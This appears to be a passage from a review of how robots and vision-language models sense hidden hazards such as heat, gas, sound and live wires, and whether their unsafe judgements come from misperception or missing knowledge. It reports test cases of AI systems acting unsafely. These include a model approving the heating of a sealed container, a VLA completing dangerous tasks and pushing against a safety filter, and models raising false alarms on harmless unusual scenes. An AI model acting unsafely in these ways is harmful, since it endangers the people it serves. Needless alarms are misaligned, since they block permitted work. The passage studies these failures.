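If a polished pan with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 150 °C (423 K) in a room at 20 °C (293 K), the camera would read about 42 °C (315 K). If the pan had a black enamel coating with an emissivity of 0.95, the camera would read about 146 °C. The formula covers all wavelengths, but a real thermal camera senses only a band, often about 8 to 14 micrometres, which would shift the 42 °C reading by a few degrees.

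A robot that knew the emissivity could solve the formula for the true temperature, but a small error in emissivity can change the result greatly. For this pan, it would calculate 102 °C if it assumed an emissivity of 0.2, and 215 °C if it assumed 0.05. It would do better to point the camera at the food or water in the pan, since water's emissivity is about 0.96.

Thermal cameras also measure only surfaces. A vacuum flask full of boiling water looks cool to them, and a thermal camera pointed at an oven window measures the temperature of the glass instead of the dish behind it.

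### Why steel burns sooner than wood

Whether a hot surface burns someone depends on its material as well as its temperature. When skin touches a thick object, the surface between them quickly settles at:

contact temperature = (e₁ × skin temperature + e₂ × object temperature) / (e₁ + e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the effusivities of the skin and the object. Effusivity is the square root of conductivity × density × heat capacity, and it measures how readily a material gives up heat on contact. The table uses rounded effusivities and assumes skin at 33 °C with an effusivity of 1,200 in the same units.

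| Object at 70 °C | Effusivity | Contact temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel | 7,700 | 65 °C |
| Glass | 1,450 | 53 °C |
| Polypropylene | 600 | 45 °C |
| Wood | 400 | 42 °C |

ISO 13732-1, a standard on burns from hot surfaces, sets different temperature thresholds for different materials. For one minute of contact, the burn threshold is 51 °C for bare metal, 56 °C for ceramic, glass and stone, and 60 °C for plastic and wood. For a one-second touch of smooth bare metal, it is about 65 to 70 °C. The material matters less during longer contact, and all of these materials have the same threshold at ten minutes (48 °C) and at eight hours (43 °C).

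Polished metal is therefore doubly dangerous, because it burns skin at lower temperatures than other materials and also looks cooler to a thermal camera. The 150 °C pan that the camera measured at 42 °C would seem safely below every threshold in the standard. A robot can't correct the reading without knowing that the pan is polished metal, so even measuring heat directly depends on recognising the material.

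### Giving thermal images to a robot

Since November 2025, at least five robot systems have given thermal images to a VLA. The simplest method is to turn temperatures into colours and treat the result as an ordinary picture. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) mapped 20 to 35 °C onto a scale from dark purple to yellowish white. π0, a VLA from 2024, received this picture in place of its outside camera view, and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) broke each request into steps.

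*Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added thermal and depth images to those from a colour camera. It trained only the part of GR00T N1.5 (2025) that produces movements and left the vision-language part unchanged, yet the robot learned to link the word "hot" with bright regions of the thermal image.

Two related systems overlay sensor readings on the relevant objects in the colour image. In *OmniVLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o (2024) names those objects, a second model outlines them, and the system fills the outlines with heat, sound or radar readings. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the VLA choose the sensor. Given "Pick up the hot mug", the VLA first outputs a code for the thermal camera and the words "the mugs", and only then receives the image with heat readings overlaid on the mugs.

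| System | Task | Trials | Camera only | With thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | Pick up the cold drink | 25 | 28% | 80% |
| ThermoAct | Pick an overheated battery off a conveyor belt | 10 | 30% | 80% |
| ThermoAct | Turn off a hot hair straightener | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| Safe-Night VLA | Pick up the hot or cold bottle | 50 | 42% | 86% |
| MuseVLA | Pick up the hot, cold or room-temperature drink | 24 | 13% | 83% |

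Overall, these gains are too large to be chance, even though some rows have only ten trials. The camera-only robot took the overheated battery about as often as if it had picked one of the three at random. The hair straightener score is how often the robot switched it off, so it doesn't show whether the robot would leave a cool one alone.

Replacing an ordinary camera with a thermal one can also make grasping harder. ThermoAct's robot sometimes hovered above low objects or needed several attempts to grasp them, which Son and colleagues attribute to losing the outside camera's depth cues. It picked up an unplugged wire in 60% of trials, compared with 70% for the robot with two ordinary cameras.

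MuseVLA's results show that a robot can also fail a task after choosing the right object. When Liu and colleagues gave their model the raw heatmaps from every sensor at once, it chose the right object in 92% of trials across heat, sound and radar tasks, but completed only 33%. Overlaying the readings from one chosen sensor on the objects raised completion to 76%. Extra training on ordinary robot videos, with objects artificially coloured to look hot or cold, raised it to 81%, and from 27% to 67% on unfamiliar tasks.

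However, painting only the relevant objects could hide a hazard. If the robot has to pick up a mug beside a hot burner, the system paints the mug and leaves the burner as it looks to an ordinary camera. MuseVLA chose the right sensor for all 200 samples from unfamiliar tasks, but the instructions included words such as "hot" and "ringing" that indicate which sensor to use. A robot told to "hand me the pan" gets no such hint but needs the thermal camera just as much.

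### What thermal images don't settle

None of these tests required a robot to decide whether an object was too hot to touch. ThermoAct's colour scale ends at 35 °C, below even the eight-hour burn threshold, so a comfortably warm mug and a hair straightener at 200 °C should get the same colour. Yu and colleagues used their camera's default colours without calibrating them to temperatures.

A thermal camera also needs a temperature difference to detect anything. In Safe-Night VLA, the hot bottle held water at about 60 °C and the cold one at about 20 °C, which may be close to room temperature. When the researchers darkened the colour images to imitate night, success with colour and thermal images fell from 86% to 22%. Adding depth images raised it to 64%, probably because they showed the shape of a bottle with little thermal contrast.

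The same system can find warm objects beneath a surface. Yu and colleagues buried a chicken wing at about 50 °C under half a centimetre of cat litter, and its heat warmed the litter's surface. The full system dug up the wing in 78% of trials, compared with 16% for the robot with only a colour camera. In a kitchen, a warm patch might reveal a hot pan under a towel.

Safe-Night VLA also includes a safety filter, but it limits the arm's movements by distance, not temperature. At each step, the filter finds the movement closest to what the VLA requested that satisfies:

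change in distance to an obstacle ≥ −γ × current distance

If γ is 0.2, an arm 10 cm from an obstacle can move at most 2 cm closer in one step, and an arm 1 cm away can move at most 2 mm closer. The filter raised the full system's success with the bottles from 72% to 82%. It protects only against obstacles included in its model of the workspace, and it would let the robot hand a scalding bottle to a child. When the filter blocked a movement, the VLA often kept outputting nearly the same one instead of backing away and trying again.

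### Comparing temperatures

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-VLA*, tried to make temperature easier for a VLA to use. Their system, from November 2026, splits each thermal image into a cold channel and a hot channel. It estimates the background's brightness from patches near the top of the image, then shifts every pixel so that the background always has the same value, μ:

k = pixel − background + μ, limited to the range 0 to 255

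cold channel = 255 × min(k, μ) / μ

hot channel = 255 × (255 − max(k, μ)) / (255 − μ)

If μ is 128, the background is 100 and a cup of coffee is 180, then k is 208. The coffee and the background are both white (255) in the cold channel, but the coffee is dark grey (94) in the hot one. The model uses the instruction to weight the two channels, then adds each to the information from the colour image. If the room and the coffee both became 20 units brighter, the channels would stay the same. This helps the robot work in different rooms, but it removes the absolute temperature, which determines whether the coffee would scald someone.

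The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on 1,307 demonstrations of six tasks and tested each instruction 20 times. Two tasks needed only colour images, and on those Thermo-VLA did slightly worse than π0.5 (2025), the VLA it builds on. The other four required sensing heat. The table gives the percentage of trials each model completed, including π0.5 when given the thermal image as an extra picture.

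| Task | Thermo-VLA | π0.5 with thermal images | ThermoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cold bottle | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| Move the hot or cold object | 86 | 85 | 55 |
| Add sugar to the coffee with less or extra ice | 58 | 50 | 0 |
| Remove the cage whose simulated mouse gives off no heat | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| Average | 86 | 68 | 38 |

More than half of Thermo-VLA's 18-point lead over π0.5 comes from the mouse task, where the robot has to choose the cage without a heat source and π0.5 sometimes chose the warm one. The two systems were equally good at moving the hot or cold object, so the separate channels seem to matter most when the target isn't the most conspicuous source of heat.

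The scores also need to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Without thermal information, Thermo-VLA still completed 45–50% of trials on the three tasks Chen and colleagues checked. The coffee task offered one hot cup and two with different amounts of ice. A robot that recognised the hot cup but guessed between the other two would be right half the time, and Thermo-VLA's 58% over 40 trials isn't clearly better. Chen and colleagues plan to add information about the size of temperature differences to help the robot tell such cups apart.

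The most worrying result for hazards came from swapping the temperatures of familiar objects, such as using cold milk where training had used hot milk. Thermo-VLA completed 60% of these trials, and π0.5 completed 10%, far below chance. π0.5 had evidently learned to associate the drinks' appearance with their temperatures and relied on that even though it had a thermal image. So a robot with the right sensor may still infer an object's state from the kind of object it is.

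### Listening without touching

Sound can reveal some hazards outside a robot's view, including those behind a door. Passive listening picks up only sounds that are already there, unlike tapping, which makes an object ring.

A robot with several microphones can also estimate where a sound comes from, because it reaches the nearer microphone first:

delay = distance between microphones × sin(angle) / speed of sound

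If a sound reaches one of two microphones 8 cm apart 0.117 milliseconds before the other, its source is 30 degrees to that side. OmniVLA and MuseVLA use more microphones to map loudness by direction and overlay the map on the camera image. OmniVLA's robot uncovered a ringing phone hidden under cloth in 88% of 25 trials, compared with 40% for a robot with only a camera. MuseVLA's best version did so in 71% of 24 trials, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score on sound tasks to the difficulty of grasping soft cloth.

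A ringing phone is loud and distinctive, so these results provide little evidence of how well a robot could recognise a gas leak by its hiss. The sounds below could warn a robot of danger, but similar hazards can be silent.

| Sound | What it suggests | A similar hazard that may be silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbling | A boiling liquid | Hot oil, or a hot pan off the burner |
| Hissing | Escaping gas or steam | A slow leak |
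| Crackling or buzzing | Electrical arcing | An undamaged live wire |
| Alarm | Smoke or carbon monoxide | Smoke in a room with no working alarm |

Alarms should be the easiest sounds to recognise, since manufacturers design them to stand out. In the United States, smoke alarms repeat three beeps and a pause, while carbon monoxide alarms repeat four beeps and a pause. Boiling is harder to judge by sound because a kettle is often loudest shortly before it boils, when bubbles form at the bottom and collapse in the cooler water above. A robot therefore shouldn't take a drop in volume to mean that the water is cooling.

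If a robot doesn't hear a pot boiling, that is only weak evidence that the pot is safe. Suppose 20 of every 100 pots on stoves are hot and eight of those are boiling. Suppose also that the robot hears boiling nine times in ten and never mistakes another sound for it. Hearing nothing then lowers the chance that a pot is hot from 20% to only about 14%. An extractor fan or the robot's own motors could drown out the boiling and make silence even less informative.

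### How gas sensors work

Many robots that search for gas use metal-oxide sensors, which are cheap and small. Each contains a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. France, Daescu and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Ghosts*, give the formula for a sensor connected in series with an ordinary resistor:

sensor resistance = (supply voltage / voltage across resistor − 1) × resistor's resistance

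With a 5-volt supply and a 10-kilohm resistor, 1 volt across the resistor means the sensor's resistance is 40 kilohms. If alcohol vapour raises that voltage to 2.5 volts, the sensor's resistance has fallen to 10 kilohms.

Metal-oxide sensors usually respond to whole families of gases. One held near the refilled spray bottle from the section on labels could detect alcohol vapour, but a harmless scented cleaner might also set it off. Electrochemical sensors, which measure the current from a chemical reaction at an electrode, are more specific but slower. France and colleagues took readings from their electrochemical sensors every two seconds and from their metal-oxide sensors every second.

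A sensor's readings in clean air also drift over time, so a fixed alarm level can become wrong. France and colleagues handle this by comparing a short moving average with a longer one:

trend = average of recent readings − average over a longer period

The trend is positive when the gas concentration is rising, whatever the sensor's baseline. The trend works well for finding a source but not for judging whether a room is safe. In a room evenly filled with gas, the two averages would become equal and the trend would fall to zero. Propane ignites when it makes up roughly 2 to 10% of the air, so a robot needs the actual concentration to know whether a leak could explode.

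Delay is another problem. In a simple model, a sensor that meets a steady concentration responds like this:

response after t seconds = final response × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

If τ is 5 seconds, a wisp of gas that lasts half a second produces only about 10% of the full response. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 2.5 metres before the sensor reached 63% of its final reading, so it might place the leak in the wrong part of the room.

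Gas in moving air arrives in wisps. *Odour sensing in turbulent plumes with high-speed electronic nose* (Dennler, Stark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that released acetone vapour in a wind tunnel and used a laser to photograph its concentration 20 times a second, alongside recordings from eight small metal-oxide sensors at 400 °C. The gas came in bursts with gaps between them, and the sensor readings followed the larger bursts with a slight lag and less detail.

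The readings depended heavily on where the sensors were. Directly downstream of the source, two of the eight sensors stayed at their maximum throughout every run, so they couldn't register any increase. When Dennler and colleagues moved the set 5 cm to one side at the lowest wind speed, none of the sensors reached its maximum. They had deliberately chosen a strong source, but the result shows why a robot shouldn't judge a whole room from one reading.

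### Finding the source of a gas

A real drone has nevertheless followed a smell to its source. France and colleagues fitted a small quadcopter with two gas sensors at the front, like a moth's antennae, and used the delay between their readings to estimate the plume's direction. They placed a diffuser of ethanol beside a fan and let the vapour spread for five minutes. The drone then searched a 200-square-metre indoor course without a map. It landed within a metre of the diffuser in all five trials of each task.

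With the simpler of two navigation methods, the search took an average of 98 seconds using metal-oxide sensors and 112 using electrochemical ones. Using a camera to confirm the source at the end saved about four seconds. The fan created a helpful plume, and ethanol was the only gas tested, so we can't infer from the perfect score how the drone would do with a slow leak behind a stove.

*OdorSpaces*, released in November 2026, covers more dangerous gases, but only in simulation. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OdorSpaces*, used a fire-safety simulator to model a propane leak and a burning pool of methanol in 42 scanned indoor scenes. The simulated robot starts up to 9 metres from the source, once there is enough gas at its location to trigger the search. Its score for each search is:

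score = shortest distance / distance travelled, or 0 if it stops in the wrong place

A robot that finds a source 6 metres away after travelling 9 metres scores 67%. The table shows the average scores on two sets of scenes, Replica and Matterport3D.

| Method | Propane, Replica | Propane, Matterport3D | Fire, Replica | Fire, Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth-inspired rules | 36% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
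| Trained navigation model | 65% | 64% | 25% | 14% |

Propane is heavier than air, so it stays near the floor and leaves a fairly clear trail. The robot tracks the fire by its carbon dioxide, which rises with the heat and collects in pockets that can be far from the flames, so following the highest concentration often leads to one of those pockets. Removing images lowered the trained model's score for fires in Replica from 25% to 16%.

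These scores come from idealised sensors that have no noise or delay and sample the air at several points around the robot. A real robot would probably do worse. Lee and colleagues also leave out ventilation and the air that the robot stirs up.

Even a robot that could find a propane leak reliably shouldn't necessarily drive towards it, because its motors and switches could ignite the gas. It may be safer to warn people to leave and call for help from outside.

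### Checking whether a cord is live

A robot can't rely on heat to tell whether a cord is live, because a cord warms up only when current flows through it. A typical thin copper cord carrying 10 amps gives off about 4.6 watts of heat per metre. When a lamp is switched off, its cord gives off no heat but may still be at full mains voltage.

Electricians often use a non-contact voltage detector, a pen that lights up or beeps near a live wire. The wire and the pen's tip act as the two plates of a small capacitor, a device that lets alternating current pass without a direct connection. The current continues through the pen and the user's body to the ground:

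current = 2π × frequency × capacitance × voltage

At 230 volts and 50 hertz, with a capacitance of one trillionth of a farad, the current is about 0.07 millionths of an amp. The user doesn't feel it, but the pen can amplify it into a signal.

The formula also explains why the pen can miss a live wire. Direct current has a frequency of zero, so the pen doesn't respond to batteries or solar panels. A grounded metal covering blocks the electric field and reduces the effective capacitance almost to zero. A flat battery in the pen or poor contact between its user and the ground can also prevent a signal. The pen can also give a false alarm on a dead wire that runs beside a live one.

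Suppose half the cords that a robot tests are live, and its voltage detector misses 5% of live cords and gives a false alarm for 10% of dead ones. If the detector stays silent, the chance that the cord is live falls from 50% to about 5%. But if the cord has a grounded metal covering, the detector stays silent whether or not the cord is live, so the chance is still 50%. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the covering would block the signal every time.

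None of the five thermal robots above carries a voltage detector, although ThermoAct's robot clears cables from around a power strip. When a person holds a detector pen, their body completes its circuit, but a robot on rubber wheels may have a weaker connection to the ground, so its detector might need a different sensitivity. The robot could check the detector on a socket known to be live before and after each test, as careful electricians do.

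A silent detector still isn't enough reason to cut a cord. Seeing the plug out of the wall is stronger evidence, if the robot can trace the cord to that plug. Even then, some appliances store a dangerous charge. A microwave oven's capacitor can stay charged after the oven is unplugged, and a non-contact detector wouldn't respond to it because its voltage is direct.

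## Do unsafe judgements come from misperception or from missing knowledge?

Some unsafe judgements come from misperception and some from missing knowledge, but many don't fit either description. In a 2026 laboratory test, VLMs that often misjudged hazards in pictures did very well when they instead read a short list of the important objects. In another test that year, accurate descriptions of whole scenes barely helped. These results suggest that models often have the facts and knowledge they need but fail to pick out the detail that matters.

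### Four ways to separate the errors

Under the formula in the first section, a perceptual error and a knowledge error can lead to the same wrong answer. A right answer, too, may not show whether the model identified the hazard. A plain safe/unsafe score counts both refusals that give no reason and answers that identify the actual hazard as correct, so *SAVeS* (2026) separates them.

| Design | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
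|---|---|---|
| Give the same scene as text and as an image | How much accuracy the model loses by having to read the picture | The text may state facts the picture doesn't show, or leave out harmless clutter |
| Add a correct description to the image | Whether the model still fails when it has the facts | The description may omit the crucial detail |
| Remove the text or the image | Which input the model's judgement depends on | The danger may appear only in the input that was removed |
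| Read the answers and classify the mistakes | Whether the model mentioned an object and misjudged it | A model can detect an object without mentioning it |

Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 scenes correctly from text but only 60 from images. The 30 additional errors may not all be perceptual, because the text can include facts that the images don't show. If the text describes a pan as hot, but the pan in the picture would look the same cold, even perfect vision wouldn't help. TouchBench addressed this problem by pairing visible and hidden versions of a property, but it included no questions about hazards.

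### Text and video in ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a test called ASIMOV-2.0 from American hospital injury reports and a set of rules inspired by robot safety standards. In September 2025 they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 which of four injuries was most likely in each of 319 short written scenarios. The models' average accuracy was 92.3%. On AI-generated videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop.

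The videos don't show the same scenarios as the text, so this is weaker evidence of misperception than it seems. All but six of the written scenarios involve a possible injury, whereas 193 of the 287 videos show no realistic injury and may be deliberately confusing. The text can also state facts that are hard to see. One written scenario describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. In a video, a model would have to identify the small object as a pill rather than a sweet.

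Models also make errors on the written scenarios, which don't require vision. Jindal and colleagues asked whether a proposed action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the chance of injury, and the best model scored 74%. When they asked how severe an injury would be after the action, the best score was 66%. These scores matter more for a robot than the 92.3% for naming a risk, because a robot has to predict the effects of its own actions.

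A third part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits. Each of 164 images comes with a rule, such as a maximum weight, and the model must point at objects the robot can handle. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

The published breakdown by category is easy to misread. It lists material properties at 20% and thermal limits at 10.8% for GPT-5, but these appear to be shares of all its violations, since the percentages fit counts out of 65. Dividing those counts by the number of images in each category gives approximate failure rates:

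| Category | Images | Share of GPT-5's violations | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material properties | 31 | 20% | 42% |
| Thermal | 18 | 10.8% | 39% |
| Gripper geometry and type | 37 | 20% | 35% |
| Commonsense physicality | 26 | 16.9% | 42% |
| Safety and special conditions | 17 | 15.3% | 59% |

On the same reading, Claude Opus 4.1 failed about 32% of the material questions. All of these models now have successors. The thermal questions also rely on visible signs such as steam and frost, so they don't test whether a model treats a pan as possibly hot when it looks cold.

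A model could violate a safety rule because it misjudges an object, misunderstands the rule or points inaccurately. In one published example, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking, glowing rope. The model correctly writes in its reasoning that the rope is hot and that the robot must avoid touching it. It then points at the rope anyway, because it has misread the request as asking for objects that break the rule.

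Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training a Gemini robotics model on 200 more images. They taught it to list every object and mark whether each satisfied the rule before pointing. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of the models tested, and its reasoning was half as long. Two hundred examples can't teach a model much about the physical world, so much of the gain probably came from the checking procedure.

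### The same scene as text and as an image

In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (2026), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues ran the matched comparison that ASIMOV-2.0 lacks. They turned written laboratory scenarios into scene graphs, which list objects, their states and their relations, such as an open bottle being near a burner. They then used an image generator to make pictures from the graphs. The final set has 1,207 images, and the models had to decide whether each scene contained an actual safety failure, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

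The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of hazards found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model (2025) | Image only | Image, model writes a graph first | Correct graph only | Image and correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
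| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

About 37% of the scenes are hazardous, so a model that labelled every scene hazardous would score 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only slightly higher when given images alone, but it made few mistakes when given the graphs.

The graphs in this table don't label anything as flammable or breakable. Adding those labels made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so missing knowledge about which objects are dangerous can't explain most of these models' errors on the images.

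Poor vision may not explain all the unsafe judgements either. The graphs contain only the key objects, so a model given a graph doesn't have to work out which objects are relevant. Given a picture of a laboratory bench, it has to notice a torn glove among dozens of other things. The pictures also seem to have been imperfect. Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to discard images that didn't match their graphs, but it agreed with human checkers only 63% of the time. That could be why adding the picture to a correct graph lowered every score. Using Gemini as the filter may also have favoured images that Gemini could read.

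Training results suggest that the difficulty lies partly in finding the relevant part of the image. The researchers trained small models to write a scene graph before answering, then added a reward for attending to that part. The reward raised the F1 score of Qwen3.5-0.8B (2026) from 0.47 to 0.71, but the larger Qwen3.5-2B improved only from 0.78 to 0.81.

### When a description doesn't help

*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a very different result. The researchers sorted 610 generated images into four groups: safe, unusual but harmless, hazardous, and both unusual and hazardous. Gemini 3 Flash described each image in a paragraph without being told what the test was about, and the researchers checked that the paragraphs were accurate and detailed enough to justify the right answer. Six models then judged the scenes from either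 the images or the descriptions.

The best F1 score for hazards was 0.84 with descriptions and 0.85 with images, although the researchers had expected the descriptions to help. Half the scenes in the balanced test were hazardous, so always answering "hazardous" would score 0.67. The models did better than that, but accurate descriptions didn't eliminate their errors.

Many of those errors came from treating unusual things as dangerous. Without worked examples, GPT-4.1 (2025) found 95% of the hazards in the images, but 31% of its alarms were false. After it saw four examples from unrelated scenes, the share of false alarms fell to 20%. The examples couldn't have improved its perception, so they probably helped it distinguish unusual things from dangerous ones. Other false alarms do come from misperception. In a separate set of photographs, models mistook ketchup on a person for blood.

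*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) traces false alarms on construction sites to a related problem: a model's learned associations between things that usually appear together can outweigh what the picture shows about where they are. This mistake involves both vision and knowledge, because the model applies generally useful knowledge even when the picture contradicts it.

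The two matched tests probably gave different results because of their text. A scene graph listing six objects directs the model towards the hazard, while a neutral paragraph leaves the model to find it. But the images also differ, since one test uses only laboratories and the other includes streets, disasters and building sites. Confirming the explanation would require running both kinds of text on the same scenes.

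### Taking away the words or the picture

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a VLM as a safety judge that could stop a robot before it completed a dangerous action. Their tests come in pairs that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stovetop. The table shows the results when they removed one of the judge's inputs.

| Judge | Input | Dangerous tasks caught | False alarms on safe tasks |
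|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Instruction and image | 87% | 15% |
| | Instruction only | 100% | 30% |
| | Image only | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | Instruction and image | 83% | 14% |
| | Instruction only | 92% | 25% |
| | Image only | 24% | 13% |

Most dangerous tasks could be detected from the words alone, and adding the picture mainly reduced false alarms. If 5 of every 100 tasks were dangerous, adding the picture would cut Qwen3-VL-32B's false alarms from about 24 to 13, but would raise the number of dangerous tasks it missed from about 0.4 to 0.8.

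The image-only scores are weak evidence of how well the judges see. The two tasks in a pair share a scene, and the instruction determines whether the power bank goes on the tray or the stovetop. Without the instruction, even a judge that recognised every object couldn't tell the tasks apart. The instructions also name the dangerous objects, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would notice an unmentioned hazard, such as metal trim on a cup.

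One result does point to a gap in knowledge or priorities. With both inputs, Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. A model that can recognise a socket can probably also recognise a wallet, so it more likely didn't classify losing a wallet as harm.

A VLA may act dangerously even when a VLM could recognise the danger. Chen and colleagues trained π0 (2024) on safe tasks only and tested it on a real arm with harmless stand-ins, including a soft mannequin for a baby. It completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the matching dangerous ones. The researchers suggest that training on movements can suppress or bypass a model's safety knowledge. Their evidence is indirect, because the model that recognised the hazards was separate from π0. After they added examples in which the robot approached and then withdrew,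 π0 completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and about as many safe ones as before.

### Classifying the mistakes

*SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of household planning, classified 162 model responses by hand to find where each one went wrong. Most models failed to perceive the hazard when they had only the image. In many cases, though, a model could perceive a hazard and pointed it out when asked about it, but left it out when describing the same scene during a task.

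*HomeSafe-Bench* tests models on 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous at home. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that perceptual errors were the most common kind when the hazard was minor. GPT-5.1 (2025) left out a key object in 48% of the least severe cases, and Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) did so in 65.5%. In the most severe cases, Qwen3-VL-30B's reasoning errors rose to 17.2%.

This pattern partly follows from the definitions. Pu and colleagues count a missing object only in cases they rated easy or medium, and a reasoning error only in cases they rated hard. If a model overlooks a socket in a hard case, their scheme can't record a perceptual error. If severe hazards are more often hard ones, reasoning errors will rise with severity whatever kind of mistakes the models make. Pu and colleagues also treat an object as missed if the model doesn't mention it, which SafetyALFRED shows can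 be wrong.

Some failures don't fit any category well. The researchers recorded almost no missed objects and no reasoning errors for HD-Guard, their own system, yet it raised no alarm in 13.5% of the videos. Its low error counts therefore don't mean it found nearly every hazard.

In one video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container in a microwave. GPT-5.1 identified both objects, praised the robot for placing the container gently and judged the action safe. HD-Guard recognised the danger, but its instructions included the rule that heating a sealed container is dangerous. The comparison shows that GPT-5.1 needed to be given the rule, but not whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it.

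### Evidence that better vision isn't enough

Several studies attribute unsafe judgements more to trouble recognising or dealing with hazards than to misperception. In *EgoSafe* (2026), which uses first-person video, GPT-5 scored 85 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference and 75 for reasoning about safety. People scored 89 and 90. Although the two scales measure different things, GPT-5 was much closer to people on description than on reasoning. A high description score doesn't rule out misperception, however, because a description can closely match the reference and still omit an important hazard, such as a frayed cord.

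*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a different test despite the similar name, had models explore simulated rooms and report hazards such as paper beside a stove. In the version updated in 2026, the best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored an F1 of 34.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 30.8. A person scored 98 on a sample of the tasks. The researchers attribute the models' low scores to weak hazard recognition.

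Their own results also suggest that part of the gap comes from poor exploration, because a model can't recognise a hazard it never brings into view. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. When the researchers prevented it from walking at all, its score fell by only 2.4 points.

The training results are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 3,000 inspections of other rooms, without changing its image encoder, raised its score from 18.7 to 45.3. The encoder must therefore have already captured enough information to detect many of the hazards the model had missed. But the trained model also walked more, and it may have learned what the test counts as a hazard. A knife on a coffee table counts as a child-safety hazard even when no child is present, so a model might see the knife and reasonably not report it.

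In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (July 2026), Sima, Wang and colleagues tested whether describing a scene first would make a simulated household robot safer. The instructions were harmless, but hazards arose as the robot carried them out. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate might find the plate dusty. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) finished the job and dealt with every hazard.

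| Help given to the model | Safe success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| Told to describe objects and positions first | 20.0% |
| A running record of objects and their states | 28.0% |
| The relevant safety rule when a hazard arises | 28.1% |
| The full system, with advice on how and when to fix the hazard | 48.7% |

When the model described the scene, it succeeded on only two or three more tasks. This doesn't rule out misperception, because the model wrote the description itself, and a model that misses a candle will also leave it out of its description. The running record, which came from a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, helped more, but mostly with hazards the robot had to fix after acting, such as a tap left on. For hazards it had to fix before acting, success rose only from 17.2% to 19.2%.

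The biggest improvement came from advice on what to do. A robot may see that the plate is dusty and know that it should be clean, but still carry on because it doesn't work out when to stop and wipe it. A better camera or a list of hazards wouldn't fix this planning error.

### Do the results conflict?

These studies mostly measure different things. Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether a scene was hazardous and supplied the relevant facts. Indukuri and colleagues asked a similar question but left the models to find the relevant facts in a longer description. Sima and colleagues required the robot to act on its judgement, which adds planning errors. The results are therefore compatible, even though text helped greatly in the first test and a description hardly helped in the other two.

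The strongest evidence for misperception is the drop in scores from graphs to images in the laboratory test, and the strongest evidence for missing knowledge is ASIMOV-2.0's written questions about the effects of actions. Failing to notice what matters is a problem between the two. It would also explain why models scored so much better in the chemical-label test described earlier when they were made to list hazards before answering.

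None of these experiments changed only an object's material or temperature. Most of the laboratory hazards were visible, and text that mentions a hot pan or a live cord supplies the fact a robot would have to discover. For hidden properties, the share of errors due to missing evidence could be much larger than these studies suggest.

A better experiment would give a model the same 100 scenes several times, adding one kind of help each time. Suppose it judged 60 correctly from the image alone, 65 with a full and accurate description, 85 when the relevant objects and states were also pointed out, and 95 when it was also given the safety rule. That would suggest that 5 errors came from misreading the image or from facts the image didn't show, 20 from overlooking what was relevant, and 10 from missing or unused knowledge. The researchers would need to add the help in different orders, since a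 model that already had the rule might notice the relevant object without help. They could then repeat the scenes with the model controlling a robot and count how often it judged a hazard correctly but still acted unsafely.

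## How does a wrong property estimate become an unsafe action?

A robot that mistakes a full pot for an empty one does no harm until it moves the pot. Several later stages could catch the mistake, but they often rely on the same description or camera as the original estimate. In tests from November 2026, a written safety policy and checks before each action cut GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs in simulation from 11% to zero. In other tests, models often caused harm after identifying the hazard correctly, so catching wrong estimates would prevent only some accidents.

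### From the image to the plan

Suppose a person asks a robot to clear the stove, where a steel pot holds three litres of hot water. The robot's camera faces the side of the pot, so the image shows the steel but not the water.

| Stage | How the error continues | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The water is out of view | A view from above |
| Scene description | The VLM writes "empty pot" | A probability, or the answer "unknown" |
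| Plan | The robot plans to carry the pot over a laptop | Asking what would happen if the pot were full |
| Safety check | A second model approves moving an empty pot | Evidence from another sensor |
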